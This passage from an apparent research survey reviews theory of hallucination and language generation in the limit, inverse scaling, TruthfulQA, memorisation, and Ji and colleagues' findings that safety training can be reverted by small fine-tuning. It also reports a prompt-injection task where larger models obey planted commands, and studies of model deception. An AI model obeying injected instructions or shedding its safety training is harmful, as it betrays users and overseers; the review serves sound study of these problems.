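A program that always replies "I don't know" makes no false statements but is useless. Kalai and colleagues also describe a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It can be perfectly reliable on the questions it covers, but it cannot predict ordinary text.

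A harder case is a model that memorises an error-free corpus and recites documents from it at random. It makes no errors, and it is also the best possible solution to maximum likelihood on that finite sample, because it matches the sample exactly. It fails only on new text, where its loss is infinite. So the bound depends both on the formula for the loss and on developers wanting a model that predicts unseen text, which is why they judge base models by their loss on held-out text.

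A model that matched the true distribution of clean text would be calibrated and free of errors, but it would need an impossibly large corpus to learn facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Later training can make a model abstain when it is unsure, although it is then no longer calibrated in their sense. They argue that common tests discourage abstaining by giving no credit for it.

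Abstaining also loses some correct answers. Kalai and colleagues tested this on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. An operator can avoid some of this loss without a new training signal by letting the model search for the missing fact. But search does not always find the answer, and then the model still has to choose between guessing and abstaining.

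### What valid examples cannot show

The bound on hallucination gives an error rate for calibrated models. An older body of theory, which began with E. M. Gold's 1967 work on language learning, concerns what any learner could work out from valid examples, given unlimited time and computing power. In this theory a language is a set of strings, which we can think of as everything that is valid to say. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the true language, and sees more and more strings from the true language. To identify it, the learner must eventually settle on the right candidate for good.

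Suppose there are infinitely many topics, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with infinitely many sentences about each. Either every sentence is valid, or exactly one topic is banned, meaning every sentence about it is invalid. The learner sees only valid sentences. If it has seen nothing about topic 7, that topic may be banned, or it may not have come up yet. A learner that concludes at this point that nothing is banned will be wrong if topic 7 never appears. A learner that always guesses that the lowest-numbered missing topic is banned will never stop changing its guess if nothing is banned.

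Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identification from valid examples is possible exactly when each candidate language has a finite set of telltale strings that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. The language with no banned topic has no such set, because any finite set of its sentences leaves out some topic, and those sentences would all still be valid if that topic were banned.

In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan gave the learner an easier task, called generation in the limit. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes it as a game. At each step, an adversary reveals a string from a language it has picked from the list, and the algorithm answers with a string of its own. The algorithm wins if, from some step onwards, all its strings are valid and have not yet appeared among the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one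 algorithm can win for any countable list of infinite languages, even when no learner could identify the true language. To win in the example with topics, the algorithm only has to write new sentences about topics it has already seen.

Their general algorithm is similarly cautious. At each step it considers a few more candidates from the list and discards any that do not contain all the examples so far. It then finds the remaining candidates that lie inside every earlier remaining one, and takes its next string from the last of these. The true language eventually becomes one of these nested candidates. After that, the algorithm always draws from the true language or from a smaller language inside it, so all of its output is valid but may cover only a tiny part of the true language.

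In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a generator that produces only valid strings can also have breadth, meaning that it can produce every valid string that was not in its training sample. They proved that if no learner can identify the languages in a collection from valid examples, then no generator that writes one token at a time can eventually achieve both full validity and full breadth for that collection. Most interesting collections meet this condition. The result holds even when the examples are random samples rather than chosen by an adversary, and when the generator can do any finite amount of computation before each token.

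In the example with topics, suppose a generator did achieve both. An adversary shows it sentences about one topic after another. At some point the generator's possible outputs must cover every topic, including some topic it has not yet seen. The adversary then holds that topic back while continuing with the others, until the generator's possible outputs no longer include it, as must happen if the topic is really banned. The adversary then reveals a sentence about that topic and holds back a different one. If this goes on forever, every topic turns out to be valid, yet the generator has wrongly excluded one again and again.

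The general proof supposes that the generator's possible outputs are exactly the valid strings. A learner could then test any string by checking whether the generator could produce it. Knowing which strings are invalid would let the learner identify the language, which contradicts the assumption that it cannot. The first proof required this check to be computable, as it always is for token-by-token generators. Later work by Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, and by Kalavasis and colleagues themselves, removed this condition.

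### What negative examples add

A learner that also receives negative examples, meaning invalid strings marked as invalid, can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable collection of languages. In the example with topics, the learner treats every topic as allowed until it receives a sentence marked as invalid, and then avoids that sentence's topic. Kalavasis and colleagues take this result as theoretical support for human feedback after pretraining.

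Likelihood training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$, the divergence between the text distribution $q$ and the model $p_\theta$. This divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a valid string, but giving probability to invalid strings increases it only by reducing the probability of valid ones. A model that otherwise matches the text but gives 2% of its probability to falsehoods therefore has an extra loss of just 0.02 nats per string. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,q)$, is infinite if the model gives any probability to an invalid string, but likelihood training does not minimise it.

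For the same reason, a warning in the text is not a negative example in the theorem's sense. The learner in the theorem can use the mark "invalid" to exclude a string, but in ordinary likelihood training the mark is just more text to predict. If a corpus shows insecure code below a comment saying that nobody should use it, likelihood training still raises the probability of that code after such a comment. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) found that models learned the code in this way, and recommends treating such passages as positive examples when selecting data.

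### When examples of harm are not enough

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) gives a more negative result for a learner that also sees harmful text. There are two unknown languages, a target language $K$ and a harmful language $H$, which may overlap. At each step the learner sees a string labelled as a member of $K$ or of $H$, and it must produce new strings that belong to $K$ but not to $H$. If only finitely many such strings exist, or none, it must eventually output a special symbol meaning that no safe strings are left. The paper proves that for some collections of languages no algorithm can meet these requirements.

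The result is compatible with that of Kalavasis and colleagues because the two learners receive different information and have different tasks. With full negative examples, the learner eventually sees every string outside the target. Here the negative examples come only from $H$, so the learner never sees strings that belong to neither language. It also cannot rely on its positive examples, since a string labelled as part of $K$ may later turn up in $H$. Its task is easier in that it does not have to achieve breadth, but it must recognise when to output nothing.

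We can adapt the example with topics to show why that last requirement is so hard to meet. Suppose sentences about every topic belong to the target language. All even-numbered topics are harmful, and so are the odd-numbered ones up to some unknown number, or possibly all of them. Whenever the learner writes about a topic that seems safe, the adversary reveals that this topic and all lower ones are harmful. If the learner never stops writing, every topic turns out to be harmful, so it should have stopped. If it stops for good, the adversary reveals no more odd-numbered topics as harmful, and infinitely many safe ones remain. Anastasopoulos and colleagues use a more general version of this argument and show that it holds even if the learner can always check whether one language contains another.

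They also argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identifying a language, because a safe generator could reveal which candidate languages contain which others. This proof looks doubtful. In the original example with one banned topic, it is obvious which candidates contain which, but the learner still cannot identify the true one. The proof assumes that by some point the examples have ruled out all the wrong candidates that could come before the true one in the ordering, but with an infinite list that point may never come. The adversary's argument does not depend on this step, so the impossibility still stands.

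Anastasopoulos and colleagues also find that safe generation is possible if every pair of candidate target and harmful languages leaves infinitely many safe strings. The algorithm can then take the smallest plausible target language and the largest plausible harmful one, and write only strings that are in the first but not the second. This seems closer to the situation of a deployed assistant, which can nearly always decline politely, in endlessly many ways. But an assistant that only declined would also meet the guarantee, so the result is little help in understanding how to combine safety with usefulness. Anastasopoulos and colleagues draw the practical lesson that a very broad definition of harm can make the task intractable, while narrow definitions may be manageable. They note that the harmful language could be as simple as all strings containing the word "bomb", which would be easy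 to avoid.

### From infinite languages to finite models

*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that generation in the limit allows arbitrary computation and assumes no probability distribution over the examples. A better architecture therefore cannot get around the framework's impossibility results. However, those results depend on infinite languages. A real model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many strings, and Kalavasis and colleagues show that learners can identify languages from a collection of finite ones. In principle, a learner could wait until it had seen every valid string. No corpus contains close to all of them, so a real model still has to handle missing strings without knowing whether they are invalid. The theorems do not predict how often a particular model will get this wrong.

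Kalavasis and colleagues also define failure very strictly, treating a generator as invalid if it gives any probability to a single invalid string. Language models give some probability to every string unless a sampling rule cuts off the unlikely ones, so they would fail this test even if they made one error in a trillion outputs. The bound of Kalai and colleagues is more informative in practice because it gives an error rate, although that rate applies to facts without a pattern and to questions that come up as often as they do in the training text.

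Work from 2026 has begun to replace all-or-nothing definitions with rates. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allow an algorithm to make errors forever, as long as they occupy no more than a given fraction of its steps. They prove that this makes it possible to generate from some collections that were impossible before, even when the fraction tends to zero. These collections are uncountable, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm already handles every countable one. But for one of their collections, no rate of error lets an algorithm cover more than a vanishing fraction of the target language.

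Panigrahi and colleagues also describe an encouraging result by Kleinberg and Fan Wei. An algorithm can eventually stop making errors and still produce, over time, at least half of any language from a countable collection, counting along a fixed ordering of the strings. Half is the best possible, because an adversary can use up the other half as examples, which the algorithm may not repeat. This is much less than the full breadth that Kalavasis and colleagues showed to be impossible, but far more than the first algorithm might cover. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds the requirement that the algorithm produce preferred strings promptly, and finds that this makes some hallucination unavoidable, although it can be made rare.

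Clean text still matters. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) reports a theorem that, when the examples include infinitely many invalid strings, generation remains possible for all countable collections only if the share of invalid strings tends to zero. A corpus with a constant 2% of falsehoods would not meet this condition, however large it became.

The field is young, and its published proofs still contain mistakes. Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, translated results from 30 papers into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They verified Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original theorem and repaired a gap in the published proof of another. Of the 405 claims they catalogued, they fully covered 217 and marked 14 as inconsistent or contradicted in their present form.

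Negative examples need not come from people. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) starts with a generator so broad that it covers all valid strings and far more invalid ones. Random samples from it are almost certain to be invalid, so the algorithm can use them as negative examples without anyone checking them. It finds a narrower hypothesis that excludes these samples, draws new ones from the overlap of the generator and this hypothesis, and repeats the process. The number of samples needed in each round grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the method relies on nearly all of the generator's output being invalid. Most of what a modern language model writes is valid, so someone or something has to judge which outputs are errors.

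## Do larger models reproduce more of what is unwanted?

The premise that greater power makes the problem worse contains five separate claims about more powerful models.

1. Unwanted output becomes more frequent.
2. The gap between what a model can do and what it does widens.
3. Bad habits become harder to remove.
4. Mistakes cost more.
5. Failures become harder to detect.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. Those about frequency and the gap concern what models write, so researchers can test them fairly directly by giving the same prompts to models of different sizes.

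A model that matches the 90/8/2 corpus gives abusive replies 2% of the time, whatever its size, so copying alone need not make unwanted output more frequent as models grow. But a larger model can match the corpus in finer detail. Suppose a tenth of the requests for help are hostile, and abusive replies follow 11% of the hostile requests and 1% of the ordinary ones, or 2% overall. A small model that cannot tell the two kinds apart will give abusive replies to 2% of each. A larger model that can tell them apart lowers its loss by about 0.013 nats per reply if it matches the 11% and the 1%.

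In this example, the overall frequency of abuse stays the same, but the larger model avoids abuse 99% of the time after an ordinary request versus 89% after a hostile one, a gap that the small model does not have.

### The Codex test

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) stated the claim about the gap early, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They trained GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of public Python code to make Codex, a series of OpenAI models with up to 12 billion parameters. They warned that such a model will write code as similar as possible to its training distribution, even when it could be more helpful.

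Informally, they call a model misaligned if it can do what people want but "chooses" not to, and incompetent if it can't. Their more careful definition avoids the question of whether a language model has intentions. Suppose the user would prefer output A and the model produces B. The model is misaligned if it can produce A and can also distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. A latent capability counts if a better prompt brings it out, or if fine-tuning does so with far less data than pretraining used.

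Chen and colleagues took 158 short programming problems and wrote subtly faulty solutions to 30 of them. Typical faults were off-by-one errors and single-character slips, in code that often ran without an error message but gave a wrong answer. They then gave Codex a new problem to solve, preceded by three solved problems whose solutions were either correct or subtly buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the difference grew with the size of the model. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

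This is a cleaner test of imitation than the one by Dinh and colleagues, whose models had to build on the faulty lines. Here the bugs were in code for other problems, so nothing prevented the model from solving the new one correctly.

Chen and colleagues consider the objection that they had found a lack of robustness rather than misalignment. The buggy prompts may have been so unlike anything in training that they confused the model and left it unable to write good code. They reply that public code is full of such bugs, which they had chosen for being common. The test design also supports them, since the prompts with correct solutions had the same unusual layout and did not do the same damage. Their case is weaker on the requirement that the model can tell what the user wants. They assumed, without checking, that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to recognise the instruction to write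 correct code.

The wider gap in points also doesn't show that larger models fail to use a greater share of their ability. In the paper's main evaluation, a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of the problems at the first attempt, and the model with 12 billion solved 28.8%. If buggy examples lowered every model's score by a fifth, the gap would be 2.6 points for the small model and 5.8 points for the large one, because the large model starts from a higher score.

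McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that Codex's absolute performance on the buggy prompts kept improving with size, so larger models did not write more faulty code. The experiment thus supports the claim that the performance gap between clean and buggy prompts grows with size, but counts against the claim that larger models write faulty code more often.

### A contest for tasks that larger models do worse

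McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find clearer cases of inverse scaling, where performance on a task gets worse as models get larger or train longer. They tested entries on models trained with between about $10^{18}$ and $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. Some were private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants could not have tuned their tasks to. Most of the models had only been pretrained.

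The contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes. There were no second prizes and no grand prize, partly because no entry showed convincingly enough that failure would matter in the real world. The organisers sorted the winning tasks by the likely cause of the trend. The last column of the table gives later results on Google's PaLM models from *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022).

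| Likely cause | Winning task | Trend on PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the prompt | Resisting Correction | Falls, then rises |
| | Memo Trap | Falls, then rises |
| | Redefine | Falls |
| | Prompt Injection | Falls |
| Imitation of unwanted patterns | Modus Tollens | Falls, then rises |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | NeQA | Falls, then rises |
| | Sig Figs | Falls, then rises |
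| | Pattern Match Suppression | Falls |
| | Into the Unknown | Falls |
| Correct but misleading examples in the prompt | Hindsight Neglect | Falls, then rises |
| | Repetitive Algebra | Rises |

Modus Tollens is the only one of the tasks attributed to unwanted imitation. A typical item states that if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. The model must say whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet, and the correct answer is yes. The small models in the contest were nearly always right and the large ones nearly always wrong. People often get this kind of inference wrong, so the training text may well contain many examples of the mistake. But the correct answer to every question in the set is yes, so a small model that always answered yes would get full marks without using any logic.

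Models also copy in tasks where memorised text overrides the prompt. In Memo Trap, for instance, the model has to write a quote that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", and larger models were more likely to write "fonder". The proverb is harmless, but the user asked for something else, so this failure is closer to the Codex problem than to copying insults or hoaxes.

Several of the trends did not continue in larger models. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. With PaLM included, only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn an easier task that interferes with the intended one. For example, when asked to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog" or "pigeon", a small model guesses. A medium-sized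 model connects beagles with dogs and answers "dog", while a larger one may notice the "not" and answer "pigeon". This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

The recovery was often incomplete. On Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model. Several model families showed the opposite pattern on Prompt Injection, where the model had to repeat or capitalise text without obeying any commands inside it. Their performance first improved with size, then fell as they became better at following instructions, including the planted ones. Models with post-training were among the worst, so likelihood training can't be the only cause.

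Wei and colleagues also put one solved example in the prompt. On each of the four tasks that still showed inverse scaling, this helped the largest model, and the trend became flat or turned upwards at the largest size. By the Codex definition, these models had latent abilities that the original prompt did not bring out.

The contest asked for tasks with inverse scaling, so its eleven winners don't show how common such tasks are. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) searched standard benchmarks and found inverse scaling on 115 problems, which made up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. On those problems, small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. Some of that difference is bound to be chance, because the paper selected problems on which the large models had done worse. The other problems, about nine in ten, did not show inverse scaling.

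### Popular misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false answers with a high likelihood under the training distribution. They expected larger models to produce more of these falsehoods but fewer mistakes that come from learning the text badly, such as errors in multiplication. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model's answer included the statement that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

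An answer is true by their standard if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as true. The table gives their results for GPT-3, which had no post-training. The last column gives the share of informative answers that were true.

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | Informative answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
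| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

Falsehoods rose from 63% of answers to almost 80% as models got larger. But at every size, about one in five informative answers was right. The small models scored better mainly because they gave uninformative answers more often.

This doesn't explain the whole trend. Lin and colleagues also compared the probabilities that models gave to fixed sets of true and false answers, a test that gives no credit for evasive replies, and larger models did worse there too. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions probably didn't cause the decline. Their selection of questions is a bigger concern, because for 437 of them they had discarded drafts that the largest GPT-3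 model consistently answered correctly. There was still a moderate decline on the other 380 questions, which they didn't filter this way. The average truth score fell from 0.378 for the smallest model to 0.258 for the one with 6.7 billion parameters, then rose slightly to 0.284 for the largest.

Post-training soon changed how truthfulness varied with model size. Lin and colleagues report that Anthropic trained a model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Among the larger versions of this model, truthfulness increased with size, whereas it had decreased without the training. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned with human preferences, also improved with size, though slowly. So did Gopher, which DeepMind had pretrained on text filtered more heavily for quality.

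The best recent evidence on base models comes from *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026), which compared 63 of them from 16 families. Within most families, TruthfulQA scores fell as models grew to a certain size, then rose. The turning point was about 0.12 billion parameters for OPT, 3.5 billion for Pythia and 7 billion for Falcon. The Phi and Qwen3 families, whose developers curated their training text more carefully, showed no decline at any size.

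The exact turning points are doubtful. The confidence interval for Pythia's runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, and the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion. Amin also reports an almost perfect negative correlation between truthfulness and reasoning scores across all eight Pythia models, which makes a recovery above 3.5 billion parameters unlikely. Newer corpora may also contain TruthfulQA's questions and answers, which have been public since 2021. The general pattern still agrees with the earlier results for Gopher. Imitative falsehoods increased with size among the small and medium-sized base models of 2021, but that trend does not extend to larger models or to models trained on better text.

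### Abuse and memorised text

The early evidence on toxicity is more limited. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison in which an automatic detector gave the highest toxicity scores to text from the largest GPT-3 models. They also cite results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, in which larger models showed more social bias in ambiguous contexts. Such bias can be measured by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to "The boy will grow up to be a good doctor" and the same sentence about a girl. Historically more doctors have been men, so a better predictor may well learn a stronger association between doctors and men.

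*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models usually produced toxic text in response to toxic prompts and harmless text in response to harmless ones. Instruction-tuned models, such as Mistral 7B Instruct, produced less toxic text than their base versions. This comparison is between base and tuned models, not model sizes, so it cannot show whether the 2021 trend persists in newer base models.

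The best evidence that larger models reproduce unwanted text more often comes from memorisation, where a model repeats passages of its training text word for word. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that the share of text that models memorised rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. McKenzie and colleagues summarise the result as a model ten times larger memorising roughly 19% more of its training data. Models were much more likely to memorise passages that occurred many times in the corpus, but larger models memorised more at every level of repetition.

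Later studies also found that larger models memorise more. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) found that the Pythia model with 12 billion parameters memorised about three times as much as the one with 70 million. *Democratizing AI* (2025) trained models further on Wikipedia pages and then checked which pages they could reproduce exactly. After six passes, models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters had memorised less than 1% of the pages, while Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters had memorised 47% and Llama 3.1 of the same size 67%. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 could reproduce more than 10% of a control set before the experiment began, which no smaller model in its family could do.

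The trend depends on how much text the models are trained on. According to *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), a model memorises up to a roughly fixed capacity, and when the dataset grows beyond that, it retains less about each document. If a developer increases the data faster than the model's capacity, the larger model could therefore memorise less of any particular page. The trend may also be different for fine-tuning. In one experiment with small models, *TRAP* (2026) found that size mainly affected how quickly they memorised examples. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) cites Carlini's relation for pretrained models and notes that little work has examined whether a similar relation holds after fine-tuning.

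Memorisation can also be useful, since a model needs it to give Einstein's birthday or any other fact that follows no pattern. The same capacity lets it store private phone numbers and copyrighted pages, and the likelihood loss rewards learning all of these alike. This is perhaps the clearest case in which a more powerful base model has more unwanted material to reproduce, though how often it does so depends on the prompt.

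### False answers from newer models

Most comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use post-trained models. Their results are more relevant to the products people use, but they can't isolate the effect of likelihood training.

In these comparisons, larger models generally know more and make fewer gross errors. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asked models about particular people, places and things. The rate of answers that misunderstood the subject altogether fell from 54.75% for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 11.91% for larger commercial ones, but the rate of answers with wrong details fell by only about 25%. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked for code that could not exist. When a request was theoretically impossible, models in the smallest size group made something up 84% of the time, compared with 32% in the largest. When the request named a software package that sounded real but wasn't, the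 rate fell only from 88% to 61%, which was not quite statistically significant. The two gpt-oss models, which differ mainly in size, both made things up in 46% of all cases.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked models 6,000 difficult questions and told them to answer only if they were confident. Accuracy rose with the number of parameters, but larger models were not consistently better at declining to answer when they didn't know. GPT-5, with its reasoning effort set to high, answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, so it answered about 49% of all the questions incorrectly. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model from Anthropic, answered only 16% correctly but was wrong on about 22%, because it usually declined when it didn't know. At least part of this difference comes from how the two companies trained their models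 to handle uncertainty, so it is weak evidence about the effect of size.

Deception is just as loosely related to model size. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that larger open models tended to be less deceptive in response to harmless prompts. However, size accounted for only about a third of the variation, and GPT-4.1 was more deceptive than GPT-4o.

Unwanted output therefore does not generally become more frequent as models grow. Reproduction of memorised text increases if the amount of data doesn't grow too fast, and popular misconceptions became more frequent over a limited range of model sizes. Bugs and errors about well-known facts mostly become rarer, while fabrication about obscure matters declines slowly or not at all.

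### Whether the gap still widens

Testing the claim about the gap requires measuring both what a model does by default and what it could do. Few recent studies measure both at several model sizes. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared code models on known bugs and fixes and found only small differences between sizes, but they did not measure how well each model could have done with a better prompt.

*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) comes closer to answering this question. It compared two ways of choosing between true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions. Picking the answer the model gave the highest probability did little better than chance. Using a simple score computed from the model's internal activations raised accuracy by 38 to 52 percentage points. Researchers can calibrate this score on about 50 labelled examples. In the Llama family, the gain was 43.4 points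 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 51.7 for the 8-billion one. In the Qwen family, it was about 42 points at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

If the activations encode which answers are true, they contain much more information about truth than the models' probabilities show. However, when the paper calibrated the score on a different set of questions, the gain on TruthfulQA shrank to between 4.8 and 12.9 points. Most of the large gain may therefore come from quirks of TruthfulQA's answers, such as their wording, rather than from a general representation of truth.

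Another way to find unused ability is to ask the same question many times. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may not know any better, but one that is right on some attempts evidently can produce the right answer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to divide a model's error into a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance:

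$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

An incoherence of 0 means a model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction. If models copy their training text, they should show considerable bias on questions where that text is mostly wrong, since a model that has learned a popular myth should repeat it fairly reliably.

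Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from post-trained Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the inconsistent share of the error stayed flat or rose, although this trend was noisy. Total inconsistency can fall even when its share of the error rises. For example, if a model's error falls from 0.60 to 0.30 while the inconsistent share rises from 40% to 60%, the variance, which is the inconsistent part of the error, falls from 0.24 to 0.18.

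Hägele and colleagues also trained small models by next-token prediction alone to imitate the steps of an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The models learned what the optimiser was aiming for sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. The training data was correct, so this result concerns the drift of long outputs rather than the copying of unwanted content. In the main experiments, too, the researchers believe that the training objective matched what people wanted reasonably well. They expect bias to dominate where the two do not match, which is the case that the argument against raw likelihood describes.

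Of the two claims, the one about a gap between what a model can do and what it does is better supported, but only in a modest form. A bad prompt can suppress more ability in a more capable base model, and likelihood training trains the model to follow worse text with worse text. The Codex experiment showed this in 2021 for models that are very small by current standards. Nobody has established that larger models leave a growing share of their ability unused, and post-training can widen or narrow the gap.

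## Are larger models harder to correct, and do their mistakes cost more?

Unwanted behavior in a base model matters less if post-training can remove it easily and permanently. Korbak and colleagues doubted in 2023 that it could, because large models are slow to forget their training data, so they argued for using human feedback during pretraining. If they were right, increasing model size would make the problem worse even where it doesn't make unwanted output more frequent.

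### Why a small correction might not last

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical reason for the same worry. They start from earlier findings that a model with careful safety training can become unsafe again after a little more fine-tuning, sometimes even on harmless data.

They treat a language model as a compression program. Arithmetic coding stores text using a model's predictions, and it uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token the model gives probability $p$. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The compressed file's length is therefore the model's loss in different units, so training for a lower loss is the same as training for a smaller file.

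Suppose a model has to compress a huge pretraining corpus together with a small set of alignment data, meaning examples of the behaviour that developers want. Ji and colleagues assume that a model of limited size can represent only part of the structure in this text, and that a larger model can represent more. Making the total file as small as possible then favours the larger dataset. They compare this to planners who send resources to a region's metropolis before its villages because they want the greatest total output.

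They then add a small amount of further text and work out how much worse the model fits the two original datasets. Up to a constant factor, the answer is

$$N_1\,\Delta_1 = N_2\,\Delta_2$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the increases in the model's divergence from each. If the pretraining corpus is 10,000 times as large, an addition that raises the loss on pretraining text by 0.00001 nats per token raises the loss on the alignment data by roughly 0.1. Two springs joined end to end obey the same law, since the stiffer one stretches less under the same pull, and Ji and colleagues call the effect elasticity.

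Their formal definition is about undoing a correction. A base model $p_{\theta_0}$ becomes an aligned model $p_{\theta_1}$ through training on a dataset $\mathcal{D}_a$. Elasticity exists if some simple procedure with a much smaller dataset $\mathcal{D}_b$ brings the model back to within a fixed distance of where it began:

$$p_{\theta_0} \xrightarrow{\;\mathcal{D}_a\;} p_{\theta_1} \xrightarrow{\;\mathcal{D}_b\;} p_{\theta_0'}, \qquad |\mathcal{D}_b| \ll |\mathcal{D}_a|, \qquad \rho(p_{\theta_0'}, p_{\theta_0}) \le \epsilon_0$$

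Here $\rho$ is a measure of how differently two models behave.

One weakness of the theorem is that it pools pretraining text, alignment data and later additions into one dataset, in which the order of training makes no difference. Real fine-tuning comes last and uses only its own data, which is why a few thousand demonstrations can turn a base model into an assistant. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common items and many rare ones. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as their main theoretical limitation. The theory therefore suggests a mechanism, but we need the experiments to tell whether it matters.

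### Tests of reverting to earlier behaviour

The first experiment tests whether a model moves back towards its base version more easily than it moves away. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, and vice versa. Training back towards the base version gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the differences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

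This is less decisive than it looks, because a loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the model's divergence from it. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, going backwards would give a lower loss even without any pull towards the base model. The experiment also does not show an effect of size. Averaged over the nine comparisons for each model, the difference was 0.024 for Llama 2 7B and 0.022 for Llama 2 13B. It was largest, at 0.032, for Llama 3 8B, which Meta had pretrained on far more text. This is consistent with the idea that more pretraining data increases resistance, but Llama 2 and Llama 3 differ in other ways too.

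The second experiment tests what Ji and colleagues call rebound. They fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 bad ones. The good and bad examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers to questions in the other. Models trained on more good examples began with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of models trained on fewer. The scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the steep fall as a return to the pretraining distribution and the levelling off as resistance to leaving it again.

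Rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' performance fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The same pattern appeared with more pretraining in TinyLlama, a small open model, when versions saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens were compared.

Quick learning of new behaviour, rather than a return to old behaviour, could also explain these curves. A model trained on ten thousand favourable film reviews has also learned how to write film reviews, so a hundred unfavourable ones need only change the verdict. And if larger models learn more from each example, they will pick up bad behaviour faster as well as good. Because the bad examples directly targeted the behaviour being tested, the experiment can't easily distinguish between the two explanations. Fine-tuning on neutral text would be a cleaner test, since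 the new examples couldn't teach the old behaviour. Ji and colleagues leave the question of how much elasticity grows with the number of parameters to future work.

### Forgetting by accident and training against a behaviour

The main objection to the persistence claim is that resistance to forgetting is easy to confuse with resistance to deliberate change. Researchers usually study forgetting by training a model on one task, then on another, and measuring how much of its ability on the first it has lost. A model that keeps its old abilities through such training is not necessarily hard to change on purpose.

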